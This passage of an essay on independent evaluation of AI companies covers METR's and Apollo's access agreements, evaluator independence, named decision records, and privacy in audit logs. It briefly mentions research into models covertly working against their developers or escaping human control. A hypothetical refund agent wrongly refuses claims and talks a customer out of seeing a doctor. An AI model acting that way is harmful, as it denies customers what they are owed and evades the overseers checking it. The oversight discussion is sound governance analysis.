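| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Everything, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic removed nothing |
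| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it |

METR's predecessor did the earliest work in the table. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asks people not to call this work an audit, because nobody expected it to affect whether the models were released.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can publish a short opinion because everybody knows which rules the accounts had to meet, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence as well as the evaluators' verdicts. Her argument applies less strongly to the refund log. The policy sets a limit of 30 days from delivery, so an auditor can report the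 number of wrong refusals and most readers will know what it means.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. The biosecurity group SecureBio is at the lowest of three evaluator levels and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

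Customer data is off limits even to METR, which matters a great deal for continuous ethical logs. METR's embedded team can examine how Anthropic trains, tests and uses its own models, but not what Claude tells customers. If the refund agent ran on Claude, no one on that team would see the claim for the shoes.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR chooses its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. It may publish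 what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

These studies are useful, and under Apollo's terms OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi is right that the studies don't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, the projects are short, and none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their criticism.

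OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so the companies can decide how much access satisfies it. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed regulating the auditors instead. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and take complaints about their conduct. A shop could use the register to find an auditor, but enrolment would not prove that the auditor was competent.

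### How independent the readers are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, so that part of the complaint is now weaker. The rest still holds, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose somebody else.

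Money threatens METR's independence less than friendship does. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by or at the direction of their employees, although the companies give it extensive free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Some evaluators have closer financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges there that no settled way to fund independent evaluation exists.

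Staffing is the hardest of Gyges's objections to answer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares METR's six people with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. AI readers would help, though METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that somebody would have to check their work.

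Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has pointed out that the tighter a company's security becomes, the harder it is to let outsiders in. OpenAI used escorts and locked-down devices to let outsiders in, but an evaluator who can work only under escort gets through fewer transcripts.

### A name on each decision

The on-call staff had an alert and knew its cause when they let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June, but the public still doesn't know who made the decision or why. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a named person to every consequential decision about an AI system, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

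For the release of version 4.2, the record might name the engineer who supplied the test results, a colleague who warned that nobody had tested late deliveries, and the head of customer service who decided to release it anyway. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would learn who was responsible for the decision and whether anybody had challenged it, but not the challenger's name, so that a junior employee could object safely. Ojewale and colleagues' approvals and waivers already identify who approved a decision. This proposal adds who objected, and requires objections to be logged before the decision so that a company can't add them afterwards and claim to have considered them.

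A named manager can easily become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that a manager could defend a reasonable release that went wrong, but not ignoring a warning without a written reason. They warn that managers would otherwise behave like surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low. At the refund company, a manager who feared blame for every wrong refusal might never release an update, even one that would fix an existing fault.

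Their case for starting small is less convincing. They examined fifty older mechanisms, such as the right of any Toyota production-line worker to stop the line, and found that almost all began as one rule adopted by one party. But those mechanisms are known because they lasted, and there might be many more rules that one party adopted and later dropped.

### Is a record without enforcement only paperwork?

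Suppose the refund company names its managers, seals its log and invites an auditor, who reports 120 wrong refusals. If nobody can make the company pay, the customers are no better off. Rosenbacke and colleagues, like Bovens, think a record is not enough for accountability unless it can lead to consequences such as correction, repayment or punishment.

The best reply is that records often exist before anyone has the power to order action, and often lead to action without it. Anthropic found its three breaches by checking transcripts it had kept, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. OpenAI says it repaired its monitoring after two visitors with no legal power showed it the gaps. A court or regulator that gains power later will also need evidence from before then, and nobody can create it afterwards.

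This supports keeping records but not relying on them. OpenAI's repairs are the weak point in the reply, because the visitors could neither insist on them nor test them. When a company disagrees with its auditor or doesn't want to spend the money, publicity may have very little effect, particularly if the harm is €85 per person.

### The customers in the log

A custodian that keeps the full log for auditors also keeps customers' personal information. People tell a refund agent why they are returning things, and the reason may be an illness, a pregnancy or a death in the family. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The refund company can justify logging the delivery date, because an auditor needs it to check a refusal, but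 it would struggle to justify keeping a customer's account of her miscarriage for five years.

The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. The refund company cannot rely on the AI Act's logging duty, which doesn't apply to it, but it can keep payment records that tax law requires and records of refusals that are still in dispute. It should also check whether a refusal was correct before erasing the record, because one of the 120 customers might ask the company to delete her data without knowing that it proves she is owed €85.

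A sealed log exists to stop anyone from removing entries, but if the log is a hash chain, the company can delete an entry's text and keep its hash, and everyone can still verify the rest of the chain. But someone may be able to work out a short text from its hash. If an entry contained only a ten-digit phone number, a thief with a good graphics card could hash all 10 billion possible numbers in seconds and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that number when it deletes the text.

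The company can also encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key, seal only the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. The entries then become unreadable in every copy, including the escrow body's, but the hashes still match because the encrypted text hasn't changed. Storing 32-byte keys for 100,000 sessions takes about 3 megabytes a day. If three parties hold shares of each key and any two shares can open an entry, two parties must destroy their shares to erase it, so the company cannot destroy evidence alone.

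Destroying the key doesn't erase a message if the key survives in a backup or a monitor has kept a readable copy of the message. The GDPR doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, and the encrypted text would become readable again if somebody broke the encryption in 20 years. The log should also record the date and reason for each destruction, so that an auditor can tell a deletion requested by a customer from a cover-up.

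Some business customers avoid the problem because their AI supplier offers them "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep their inputs and outputs. If the retailer had such an agreement, its own log would be the only record of the refusals. Hospitals and banks have the strongest reasons to ask for these terms, so a supplier that looks for misalignment in its stored conversations will tend to miss the settings where a mistake could do the most damage. In those settings, either a monitor has to check each session as it happens or the customer has to keep the log and search it.

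### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the chatbot used its articles. Meanwhile, users were deleting conversations, and OpenAI normally erases deleted conversations within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

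OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved. The affected users were not parties to the case, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper.

The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The newspapers suing OpenAI had asked for 120 million and accepted its offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She reasoned that conversations that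 copied no article could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

The courts gave the users some protection. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, and a protective order limits what the newspapers' lawyers and experts may do with it. But removing names and addresses doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the user has described her job, her town and her divorce.

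A refund company that keeps a full log runs the same risk of being forced to disclose it. A shoe manufacturer in a dispute about defective soles might demand every complaint about its shoes, and a court could still order disclosure if an escrow body held the log. Deleting records early, on a fixed schedule adopted before any dispute, protects customers better than promising confidentiality. But it also destroys evidence that a wrongly refused customer might need, so the company might keep the full text for six months and only the dates, amounts and versions after that.

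### Counting without reading

Aggregate analysis avoids part of this conflict. A program analyzes the sessions where they are stored and releases only totals. Anthropic used this approach to study the values in Claude's conversations. The consumer authority could learn that the monitor's flags on slow deliveries had nearly tripled under version 4.2 without reading any messages. Evaluators who are not allowed to see customer data could work the same way.

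Small totals can identify people, so the program has to suppress them. If it publishes no total for groups smaller than 50 sessions, the authority can't see the 14 flagged sessions about slow deliveries on the first day and has to wait until the fourth, when there are about 56. The program must also prevent people from subtracting one total from another to learn about an individual. If it releases a total for 500 customers and then the same total without one of them, the difference reveals how the agent treated that customer.

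The authority also has to trust the program, so it could write the program itself and have the company run it. If the program also computes the Merkle root of the entries it reads, the authority can compare that root with the one the outside witness holds to check that the company didn't leave out any sessions. A dishonest company could still report false totals alongside the correct root, unless an inspector watched the run or the computer could prove which program it had run.

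Totals are enough to detect a fault and to compare versions. They don't contain customers' addresses or the text of conversations, such as the one in which an agent talked a customer out of seeing a doctor. But to repay the 120 customers, somebody has to open their entries one at a time.
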